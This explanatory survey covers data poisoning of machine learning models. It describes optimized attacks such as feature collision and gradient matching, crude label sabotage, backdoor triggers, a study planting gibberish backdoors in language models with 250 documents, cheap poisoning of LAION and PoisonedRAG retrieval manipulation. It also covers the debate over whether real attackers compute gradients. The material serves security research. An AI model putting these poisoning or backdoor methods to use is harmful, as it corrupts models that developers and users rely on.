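# Do real attackers poison training data the way researchers do?

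## What is data poisoning, and what do researchers disagree about?

Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change what a machine learning model does. An attacker adds, alters or mislabels training examples. When someone else trains a model on that data, the model behaves as the attacker wants at least some of the time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea to a 2006 attack on software that writes detection signatures for computer worms and a 2008 attack on a spam filter.

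*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) studies one kind of data poisoner, an attacker who wants an image classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. This attacker has a copy of the neural network that the victim uses to turn images into numbers. A program makes repeated small changes to an ordinary photograph of a dog until the network's numbers for it nearly match those for the fish. The program chooses each change using a gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the difference between the two sets of numbers. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". The researchers added one such image to about 1,800 training photographs and repeated the experiment 1,099 times, with a different dog or fish as the target each time. The retrained model got the target wrong every time.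 These conditions favored the attacker, because the victim retrained only the last layer of the network, which had more adjustable numbers than there were photographs. When the victim retrained the whole network, the attack took about 50 doctored images and worked at most 60% of the time.

The other attacker is a worker employed to label data. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. One replied that a partner's employees, who felt threatened by automation, "either stall or sabotage the labeling effort". A worker can sabotage labels by typing the wrong word, without a copy of the model or any calculation.

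The doctored dog is an optimized poison, which means someone computed its content, usually with gradients, to have the greatest effect on a model. The wrong label is a crude poison, which someone makes by hand, with a simple rule or with ordinary text generation, without computing its effect on any model.

### How training data shapes a model

A model is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training feeds it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the outputs mostly fit. The parameters then encode a rule, such as how to tell dogs from parrots, that came from fitting the examples rather than from a person writing it down. Someone who controls some of the examples therefore has some control over the rule.

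A classifier works like a line separating two groups of points, such as dogs and parrots. Each training example affects where the line goes, so a few false examples in the right place can shift it. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example. A company floods your inbox with junk mail that contains a competitor's name. Your spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's real promotions to the spam folder. Language models work on the same principle, except that they learn to predict the next piece of text. If enough documents follow a certain phrase with nonsense, a model that learns to predict those documents will produce nonsense after the phrase.

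Bad training data counts as poisoning only if someone corrupted it deliberately, though accidental corruption can have the same effect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses this distinction to separate poisoning from model collapse, the decline of generative models that train on model-made data. The distinction can be hard to make in practice. A practitioner surveyed by Grosse and colleagues described something "kind of like a poisoning attack," in which a single family of malware became so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The cause was a badly configured filter. Anyone counting real attacks has to rule out accidents like this one.

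### Where an outsider can reach the data

The web is the most open route, because developers of large models scrape text and images from public pages and anyone can publish a page. Some datasets are even easier to tamper with because their publishers distribute a list of web addresses and users download the content themselves. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images) at about $60.

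Users are another source of training data, because spam filters and malware scanners retrain on what people report or upload. Hired workers are a third, and they matter more now that developers fine-tune language models, in a later stage of training, on examples and ratings from human contributors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply this material, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning.

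Then there is everything that developers take ready-made. Collecting and labelling data costs a lot, and many organizations download a dataset that somebody else assembled. Many also download a model that somebody else trained, or pay a third party to do the training. In that case the victim may never see the data at all and can only check that the finished model scores well on a test set, which a carefully poisoned model will do. (If the supplier edits the parameters directly and leaves the data alone, Vassilev and colleagues speak of model poisoning.)

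These routes do not reach all training data. If a hospital trains only on its own clinical records, its data includes no web pages that an attacker could buy, and the people who could poison it are mostly the hospital's own staff and suppliers.

### Kinds of poisoning

*Availability poisoning* makes a model worse overall. If an attacker swaps the labels "dog" and "parrot" on many of the training photographs, the classifier will make mistakes on dogs and parrots in general. Some researchers call this indiscriminate poisoning. It is hard to hide because the damage shows up in the ordinary accuracy figures.

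*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses. In the fish photograph example, the attack by Shafahi and colleagues lowered accuracy on other inputs by 0.2% on average, too little for a victim to notice.

A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets, a 2017 demonstration, a traffic-sign classifier identified stop signs correctly unless they had a yellow sticker on them, in which case it classified them as speed limit signs. A backdoor attack requires an extra step, because someone has to add the trigger to the input, in this case by putting the sticker on the sign.

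Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are methods an attacker can use for several of these aims. *Label flipping* changes only the labels of examples, as when someone marks junk mail as legitimate. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters an example's content but leaves its label true, so it still looks correctly labelled to a human checker. The doctored dog is a clean-label poison used in a targeted attack. The method suits an attacker who can submit data but can't control how others label it, such as someone who uploads a file to a malware-sharing service, where antivirus programs assign the label.

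An attacker who can write labels doesn't need to compute anything to make a model misread one photograph. A few copies of the photograph with the wrong label are enough. Vassilev and colleagues say this is why researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker doesn't control the labels. The two attackers at the start of this section therefore differ in access as well as skill, since one can place an image but not label it, and the other can label images but not change them. Much of the optimization in the literature is a way to work without the control over labels that a disgruntled labeller already has.

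### Describing an attacker

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. Most poisoning papers specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) and *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argue that threat models should also include cost, because people attack when they expect to gain more than they spend.

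A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most observe its outputs. Black-box attacks are not always as realistic as the term suggests. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that most black-box poisoning attacks rely on a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. The attacker computes poisons against the surrogate and hopes that they also work on the victim's model. Training a good surrogate requires data that resembles the victim's and some idea of what kind of model the victim will use.

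This table describes the two attackers in these terms. The survey reply about the labellers is one sentence long, so their column is partly inferred from what the job involves.

| | The doctored photograph | The sabotaged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One chosen image misread, all else normal | A worse model, or a delayed one |
| Knowledge | The network and its parameters, but not the training data | None of the model |
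| Capability | Add an image; no control over its label | Enter labels; no control over the images |
| Cost | Up to 1,000 rounds of computation per image, and the expertise to set them up | Almost no effort, but a risk of dismissal |

### Evasion and retrieval manipulation

Arguments about poisoning often borrow evidence from two neighbouring kinds of attack.

*Evasion* changes an input to fool a trained model. Stickers that make a car misread a stop sign are evasion if the car's classifier learned from clean data. If somebody had planted photographs of stickered signs in the training set, the same stickers would be the trigger of a backdoor. An attacker who cannot change the input cannot use evasion. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, a retailer wants a competitor's emails to land in the spam folder. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can send mail that the filter will learn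 from.

The current debate over whether attacks are realistic is largely about evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors impractical, because a real intruder cannot see the detector's gradients and usually cannot query it either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) defends a gradient attack as a fair stand-in for an attacker without gradients, who could make random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best. Neither argument fully applies to poisoning. Trial and error is easy for an evader who can submit one variant after another to a live system, but a poisoner learns whether a poison works only after someone has trained a model on it, which may take months and may never happen. The poisoner also often cannot know the victim's parameters even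 in principle, because the model does not exist yet.

*Retrieval manipulation* means planting content that a chatbot finds by live search. The chatbot repeats the planted content, but its parameters don't change, so the effect ends when the page is removed. Vassilev and colleagues therefore treat control over training data and control over the documents a model reads at run time as separate capabilities. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* instead groups them under data poisoning, listing the $60 attack on LAION-400M next to PoisonedRAG, an attack in which five planted documents per question steered a retrieval system more than 90% of the time. Five documents can be enough when a search engine puts them in front of the model, but that figure doesn't show how many an attacker would need among the billions of pages in a training set.

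### The dispute

Researchers disagree about three things, and it helps to keep them apart:

1. Do the attackers in research papers resemble the attackers who exist?
2. Does an attacker need optimization to do harm?
3. Should research follow observed attackers at all?

Some researchers argue that the attacks studied in research don't resemble real ones. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues hold that known attackers mostly guess. Their case studies concern evasion, but others have made similar criticisms of poisoning research. In their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found research "too generous with the attacker", particularly about how much of the training data an attacker can change. They also found that all six kinds of attack they examined, including poisoning and backdoors, could apply to systems in use. Cinà and colleagues, who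 specialize in poisoning, criticize attacks in their own field that require control of the entire training set.

Experiments can test whether poisoning requires optimization. Cinà and colleagues, in the longer of their two surveys, write that a fixed trigger takes little computing to make, while optimizing the poison takes more but can make it stronger and harder to spot. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor in language models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 documents, which they wrote without using gradients. Each document consisted of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random gibberish. However, the backdoor only made the models output gibberish, and one more useful to an attacker might be harder to make.

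The last disagreement is about the purpose of research, which counting incidents can't settle. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but defend them as worst-case analysis, which tests a system against the strongest attacker a threat model allows, even if no one has seen such an attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as research but object to using it to guide companies, which have limited budgets and good reason to deal with common threats first. They also admit that the record of real attacks is limited, and conclude that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients but nobody can prove it yet.

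Whether real attackers resemble the ones researchers study is a separate question from how much harm they can do. Suppose that no attacker has ever computed a gradient. If crude poison works well, that is bad news for defenders, because far more people can carry out the attack. If crude poison works badly, the absence of attackers who optimize their poison is reassuring, but only while it lasts. Someone who cites the slogan as a reason to relax is therefore assuming, without showing, that real attacks do little harm.

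## How is an optimized poison made, and what must its maker know?

Early poisoning attacks needed little computation. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how to ruin SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how common it is in spam compared with legitimate mail. The attacker sends the victim emails that contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim correctly marks them as spam, the filter trains on them, and ordinary words start to count as signs of spam.

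An example shows why this works so fast. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "invoice" occurs in ten of the legitimate emails and none of the spam. Its raw spam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0. Add 101 dictionary emails to the spam and the score rises to about 0.91, because the word now occurs in 2% of spam and only 0.2% of legitimate mail. In the experiments, 101 emails, or 1% of the training set, were enough to make the filter useless to most users. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than the dictionary because it included common slang and misspellings. The attack is conspicuous, since 204 of the Usenet emails contain more than six times as many words as all the original mail in the training set.

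The attacker needs to know only what language the victim's emails are in. Nelson and colleagues showed theoretically that this crude poison is close to the best possible one. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and a higher word score never makes an email look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's next email therefore does best to include every word there is, and a dictionary is a fair approximation. An attacker who knows more can use fewer words in a "focused" version, which involves guessing words from one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and sending spam that contains them. Guessing 30% of the words was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

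Most classifiers have no such shortcut, because the effect of one training example depends on all the others. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) therefore uses gradients. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap the data allow. The attack starts with a copy of a training image and gives it the wrong label. A program then trains the classifier, uses the gradient to find the small change to the image that would most increase the error on held-out examples, makes that change and repeats until the error stops rising.

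They tried this on handwritten digits, with 100 training images and a single poison. In the runs they show, the error rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting error already included the effect of one mislabelled image, so the rise came from optimizing that image. Results varied a lot between runs, which they put down to the small datasets. In one run the poison was a 7 labelled as a 1, and the program straightened its lower part until it looked more like a 1.

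### The bilevel problem

Anyone who optimizes a poison has to predict what the victim's model will learn from it. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, meaning an optimization problem with another one inside it. Cinà and colleagues use this form for all the main kinds of poisoning. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; G(\theta^{*}) \quad \text{such that} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup P_{\delta},\, \theta)$$

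The part on the right is the victim's training. $D$ is the clean data, and $P_\delta$ is the set of poisons after the attacker has changed them by $\delta$. The victim looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the training error $\mathcal{L}$ on all this data, and $\theta^*$ is the result.

The part on the left represents the attacker's choice. The attacker wants to choose, from the permitted changes $\Delta$, the one that maximizes $G$, which measures the attacker's success with the trained model. In availability poisoning, $G$ is the model's error on clean examples. In targeted poisoning, $G$ is high when the model gives the attacker's answer on the target and stays accurate on everything else. A backdoor uses the same kind of $G$, but its targets are inputs that contain the trigger.

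The poison affects $G$ only through the training. To improve a poison with gradients, the attacker must therefore calculate two things and multiply them:

$$\nabla_{\delta} G = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta} G$$

The last factor is how the attacker's success depends on the model's parameters, which is easy to compute for most models. The other factor is how the trained parameters would change if the poison changed slightly. This is the derivative of an entire training run, and the methods below differ mainly in how they calculate or avoid calculating it.

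### An example small enough to do by hand

A simple example is a classifier that sorts single numbers into class A or class B. The victim's training data has nine class-A points with a mean of 0, and class-B points with a mean of 4. Training sets a threshold midway between the means, at 2.0, and the classifier labels everything below it A. An attacker wants 2.3 to be classified as A and can add training points labelled A.

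One poison at position $x$ raises the mean of class A to $x/10$, which puts the threshold at $2 + x/20$. Moving the poison one unit to the right raises the threshold by 0.05 (the gradient), however far out the poison already is. So the attacker should place the poison far to the right, and any position beyond 6 works. For example, a poison at 10 moves the threshold to 2.5, and the attack succeeds. The attacker needed to know little more than which direction to move the poison. Biggio and colleagues found the same effect in a two-dimensional test of a linear classifier, where the error grew without limit as the poison moved away. When they confined the poison to a box, it ended up in a corner.

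Now suppose the victim filters the training data and rejects any value above 3. The attacker's best remaining position is exactly 3. One poison there gives a threshold of 2.15 and two give 2.27, neither of which is enough. Three give 2.375, and the attack works again.

With the filter in place, the attacker has to know much more. They need to know the filter's limit, because a poison at 3.1 is wasted. They also need to know the amount of clean data, because with ninety clean class-A points instead of nine, they need 23 poisons instead of three. Without the filter, an attacker who didn't know the amount of clean data could use a single poison at 100, which succeeds in both cases. However, with nine clean points, that poison would push the threshold to 7 and the classifier would label typical class-B points as A, which a victim would notice. Knowledge matters most when something constrains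 the attacker, such as a filter, a limit on the number of poisons or the need to leave other results unchanged. Attackers in the image-poisoning literature usually face several of these constraints at once.

### Back-gradient optimization

Biggio and colleagues could differentiate the equations that describe exactly where a support vector machine's training ends. The same approach fails for neural networks. It requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. A small network with 450,000 parameters would need a matrix with about 200 billion entries. The equations also hold only if training has reached an exact optimum, and people usually stop training a neural network before that.

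Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, treated training as a list of steps instead, and differentiated through the list. The method works like this:

1. Copy a training example, change its label and add it to the data.
2. Train a model on the result for a fixed number of steps, typically between 60 and 200.
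3. Measure the error on held-out examples and compute how it depends on each of the final parameters.
4. Go backwards through the training. At each step, undo the parameter update to recover the earlier parameters, and add up how a small change in the poison would have affected the final error.
5. Move the poison slightly in the direction that increases the error, keep it within the permitted range, and return to step 2.

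Undoing the updates saves memory, because the attacker doesn't have to store every intermediate version of the model. Stopping the training early saves time.

The attack worked well against simple models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and the error of a small neural network to 25%. The attacker could also choose which mistakes to cause. In a test with ten handwritten digits, poisoning less than 4% of the training data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model misclassified them as 3s.

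The method ran on a larger image network, the one with 450,000 parameters, but ten poisons among 1,000 training images raised the network's error only slightly, and not significantly. Ten poisons optimized against a linear classifier raised that classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random wrong labels raised it to 2.1%. Muñoz-González and colleagues took this as a sign that deep networks may resist small amounts of poison better than simple models do, but they tested only three digits and called the experiment a proof of concept.

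### Feature collision

The doctored dog from the previous section is the product of a method that leaves out the victim's training altogether. Shafahi and colleagues look for the image $x$ that minimizes

$$\|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the target (the fish), $b$ is the original photograph of the dog, and $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. The left-hand term is small when the poison's features are close to the fish's. The right-hand term is small when the poison's pixels are close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets how much this term counts. The program alternates between changing the pixels along the gradient that brings the features closer to the fish's and moving the pixels part of the way back to the dog's.

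When the victim retrains only the last layer, $f$ stays fixed and training changes only the decision boundary. The poison sits next to the fish in feature space but has the label "dog", so training turns the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the fish usually ends up there too. In the experiments the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average.

If the whole network retrains, a single poison fails. The network adjusts its early layers until the doctored image has dog-like features again, which no longer match the fish's. Shafahi and colleagues dealt with this by using multiple poisons, each made from a different photograph with a faint copy of the target laid over it, at up to 30% opacity. This makes it hard for the network to separate the target from all of them. Blending two pictures takes no knowledge of the model, but the attack failed when the researchers left out the blending,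 the variety of photographs or the optimization. Choosing an easy target also helped. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% for randomly chosen ones.

Cinà and colleagues state that feature collision fails once the victim updates the layers that produce the features. This claim is a little too strong, given the results with blending, but it holds for the basic method on deep networks. Nightshade, a tool for artists who want to poison image generators, also matches features.

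### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack designed to work when the victim trains a network from scratch. It imitates the effect of adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label, which would push the network's parameters in a certain direction during training. An attacker who can't add that mislabelled image can still alter other, correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the parameters the same way.

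The attack measures how well the two directions agree with their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they are the same and −1 when they are opposite, and it minimizes

$$1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x^t, y^{\text{adv}}),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i)\Big)$$

The gradient on the left comes from the target $x^t$ with the attacker's label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The sum comes from the $P$ poisons, each an ordinary image $x_i$ with a small change $\Delta_i$ and its true label $y_i$. The attacker matches only the direction of the gradients, because their size varies too much during training to match throughout.

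To make the poisons, the attacker takes a network already trained on clean data and picks some images from the class that the target should be assigned to. A program adds small random changes to these images. It then adjusts the changes 250 times to align the gradients, and after each adjustment it reduces any pixel change that is too large. The procedure runs eight times from different random starts, and the attacker keeps the best set of poisons.

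Geiping and colleagues prove that if the directions agree at every training step and the steps are small enough, each step that reduces the victim's training error also reduces the attacker's error on the target. This condition is demanding because the program aligns the gradients for one fixed set of parameters, while the victim's network passes through thousands of others, where the alignment isn't guaranteed to hold. In their measurements, the average agreement stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas it was mostly negative on clean data.

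Gradient matching worked far better than earlier methods. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the attack altered 0.05% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A newly trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, then misclassified the target 80% of the time. Making the poisons took less than four hours on a graphics processor. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison, an attack that approximates the bilevel problem by simulating training steps on 24 models, would have needed more than 500 days. On a smaller dataset, gradient matching succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 90% of trials, compared with 1.25% for feature collision. Feature collision did reach 52.5% on a shallower network with looser limits on the pixels.

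A wrong guess about how the victim trains can make an attack much less likely to succeed. Many people who train image classifiers randomly crop, shift and flip the pictures so that the network doesn't memorize them. An attack that didn't account for this succeeded every time against a victim who left the pictures unchanged, but 32.5% of the time against one who altered them. When the attacker applied random crops and flips while making the poisons, success against the victim who altered the pictures rose to 91%.

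### What each method requires

The table describes each attack in its standard form, before the attacker replaces missing knowledge with guesses.

| Method | Clean training data | Architecture | Training recipe | Target input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack | Only the language of the emails | That the filter scores individual words | That the filter trains on the attacker's emails as spam | None |
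| Gradient attack on a support vector machine | All of it | Yes | Yes | None, only similar held-out examples |
| Back-gradient optimization | All of it | Yes | Yes, to simulate and reverse it | None for availability poisoning; similar examples for targeted poisoning |
| Feature collision | None | Yes, including the trained parameters | That the early layers stay fixed | The exact image |
| Gradient matching | Only the images to alter | Yes, and a trained network of that type | Little, though it helps to expect crops and flips | The exact image |

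Some of these requirements are harder to meet than others. Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but defended it as worst-case analysis. Attackers can sometimes get the parameters because, as Shafahi and colleagues point out, many developers build on the same few public networks, which anyone can download. With gradient matching, an attacker can also use a downloaded model to poison ImageNet without training an ImageNet classifier.

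The later attacks require less knowledge of the training data and more knowledge of the target. The 2012 attacker needed the victim's training data but no particular target, while the 2020 attacker can do without most of the data but must have the exact picture that the model is meant to misclassify.

### Surrogates and what transfer costs

An attacker who lacks the victim's data or model can use a surrogate. Poisons made against a surrogate are often weaker on the real model, and how much weaker depends on how similar the two are.

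Muñoz-González and colleagues tested this on spam and malware. Poisons made against one linear classifier worked almost as well on another. They did less harm to a small neural network, and poisons made against that network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. On images, poisons optimized against a linear classifier had no effect on a larger network, and those optimized against the network did no more harm to the linear classifier than random wrong labels. These tests still favored the attacker, who had the victim's exact training data and lacked only the model.

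Feature collision has the same problem, since another network assigns different features to the same image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes the original attack as reliable when the attacker has the victim's network, and proposes making poisons against several networks at once. The method rescales the feature distances so that no single network dominates the result. It was designed for victims who fine-tune an existing model. In a benchmark where victims trained from scratch, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

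Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same benchmark with poisons made on a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials against other ResNet-18s, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11, an older and quite different design. When they made the poisons on a mixture of all three designs, success against VGG11 rose to 35%. They conclude that an attacker can easily avoid the drop in success this way. But VGG11 was part of the mixture, so the result shows that an attacker can hedge between several guesses when one of them is right. It doesn't show what happens when the victim uses a design the attacker never considered.

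They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a real service that trains a classifier on data a customer uploads. They couldn't inspect its model. They allowed pixel changes of up to 32, four times the limit in the ImageNet result above. The attacker's label was the model's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five answers in all of them. The test covered a single target, and a top-five place is a weak success for an attacker who needs the model to make a particular mistake.

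The attacker needs the actual target to make the poison. They can guess at the model's architecture and average over several guesses, but there is no particular reason to expect a poison made for one photograph to work on another.

### Criticism from within the field

Battista Biggio was the lead author of the 2012 attack paper and co-wrote the back-gradient paper. He also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the survey in which Cinà and colleagues make three main complaints about poisoning research.

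One is the amount of computation required. Solving the bilevel problem directly still takes too much computation for networks with millions of parameters, and the shortcuts have weaknesses. They would like researchers to borrow faster methods from other fields that face similar nested problems, as the back-gradient attack did. They also cite their own work, in which a simple heuristic did well against linear classifiers with much less computation, so solving the full problem may not always be worth the extra computation. Gradient matching partly addresses this problem, since it takes only four hours on one graphics processor. But in the main experiments each set of poisons served only one target, so the attacker has to repeat the computation for each new one.

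They also object to unrealistic threat models, such as those that give the attacker almost the entire training set. They accept such attacks as worst-case tests, but say that nobody knows how well the attacks would work against production systems. They recommend limiting what the attacker knows and can change, evaluating attacks on real applications, and assuming that the defender will respond. In 2022, they still considered it an open question whether anyone could seriously damage a deep network's overall accuracy under practical conditions.

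The remaining complaint is about how researchers score targeted attacks. Shafahi and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues optimized their poisons for particular test images, then measured success on those same images. Biggio and colleagues and Muñoz-González and colleagues had optimized on one set of examples and tested on another. When the target image is the same in both stages, a high success rate doesn't show whether the attack would work on a slightly different version of that image.

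Geiping and colleagues illustrate their threat model with someone who wants a luggage scanner to classify a particular suitcase as safe. The poisons would be made for one image of the suitcase, but the scanner will produce a new image, from a different angle and with different contents around it. Their experiments don't test whether the attack would still work on the new image. This matters less when the target is a digital file that the attacker controls. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware and wants a detector to pass it. That person can submit exactly the same file that the poisons were made for.

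## Where does the claim that real attackers do not compute gradients come from?

In July 2022, 24 people met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Most were academics, but a few worked for companies such as Facebook, Google and the antivirus firm NortonLifeLock. The opening talk was about a survey in which practitioners saw little reason to defend their models. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry then kept saying, "Real attackers guess". On a call a week later, Giovanni Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi began to wonder whether real attackers compute gradients. Their paper came out that December, and five of its six authors had been at the seminar.

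*Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2022), the seminar's official record, also summarizes a talk on poisoning, in which Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor repeated the complaint from Cinà's survey that many poisoning attacks are unrealistic. Another speaker reported that poisoning and evasion happen in practice, though neither seems frequent yet. However, the case studies in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" are all about evasion.

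### Earlier critics

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had already made this complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They criticized papers on defending classifiers against changes too small for a person to notice, calling these problems "toy games" with no connection to any specific security concern. One of their examples is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognizes copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture or one filmed off a television screen, and real pirates use both tricks. Modern Descartes' blog essay on the paper, *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), adds that anyone who wants to hide a stop sign from a self-driving car could dangle a fake branch in front of it.

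Gilmer and colleagues objected to tiny changes, not to gradients. They exempted some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism, and they treated poisoning as a separate problem. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) raised a broader doubt about how the field's standard threat model applied to deployed systems at all.

Two later critics had closer ties to the Dagstuhl group. Carlini, in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a 2021 talk, asked whether each attack had new ideas, a real target and a realistic threat model. Only attacks on ad blockers met all three criteria among the talk's examples. Carlini helped organize the seminar the following year. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, described lessons from a Microsoft team that tested systems relying on machine learning by attacking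 them. Researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on such attacks in six years, but ordinary measures like access control still did the most to protect the models. Anderson became the second author of the gradients paper, which added records of what attackers had done to a commercial system. The earlier criticism had mostly lacked such records.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues started with the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then turned to a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The software uses several image classifiers, for example to identify the logo on a page. It sends pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts.

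In July 2022 this happened with 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through them for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. They stopped when they had 100 candidates, after viewing about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded had confused the detector only because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

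The 100 candidates used simple tricks, none of which requires computing a gradient. The phisher had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 13 had no logo. Others had cropped images or misspellings such as "Passwrd". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

The sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a phisher had fooled the detector completely, it would have passed the page as safe and no analyst would have looked at it. An attacker using gradients would aim for that result, so the study left out the pages where such an attacker was most likely to be found. The researchers also chose their candidates by eye, and a change designed to be invisible wouldn't stand out in a screenshot.

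There are still good reasons to doubt that phishers were computing gradients against this detector. They couldn't see inside it, and to learn how it had classified a page they would have had to buy the company's product, visit their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is stronger than its finding, which rests on this kind of plausibility. They write that easy tricks work, so an attacker would sensibly choose them, but that they can't be certain. It is extremely hard to tell whether a page came from a gradient or an educated guess, and the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to produce.

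A follow-up study, which Apruzzese co-wrote, found that the crude tricks have a price. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed some of the 100 pages to 235 people and ordinary phishing pages to another 235. Everyone knew that the test was about phishing. People recognized the evasive pages more often than the ordinary ones, so a phisher who gets past the detector this way probably loses some victims. A more careful attack might pay off, but it wouldn't have to involve gradients. The researchers got pages past a detector of their own by adding a background image, and these fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. (Yuan and colleagues also describe the 9,000 pages as ones that the company's detector missed. The original paper says only that it was uncertain about them.)

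### Facebook's four layers

Another case study describes how Facebook stops spam. A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get through four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also blocks anyone who sends the system a rapid series of test posts.
2. The access layer checks whether the account got its permission to post legitimately, which catches fake and stolen accounts.
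3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from a normal user's, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

The deep learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last layer. A spammer who fails doesn't know which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

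One of the paper's reviewers objected that a malicious user can behave much like the millions of people who upload pictures every day. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that low-volume spammers who imitate ordinary users are harder to detect, but replied that such imitation takes a lot of effort and a single spam post earns very little. Professional spammers therefore have to post in bulk, which makes them easier to detect.

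This case study explains why a gradient computed against one classifier wouldn't be enough to spread spam on Facebook. It contains no figures on attacks and doesn't show what Facebook's attackers do.

### An evasion contest

The third case is a contest that ran for 42 days in August and September 2021. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to rewrite the code so that the pages looked the same but got past seven detectors. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but they could submit pages and read the scores. Ties went to the team that had made the fewest queries. Four teams got every page past every detector.

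| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

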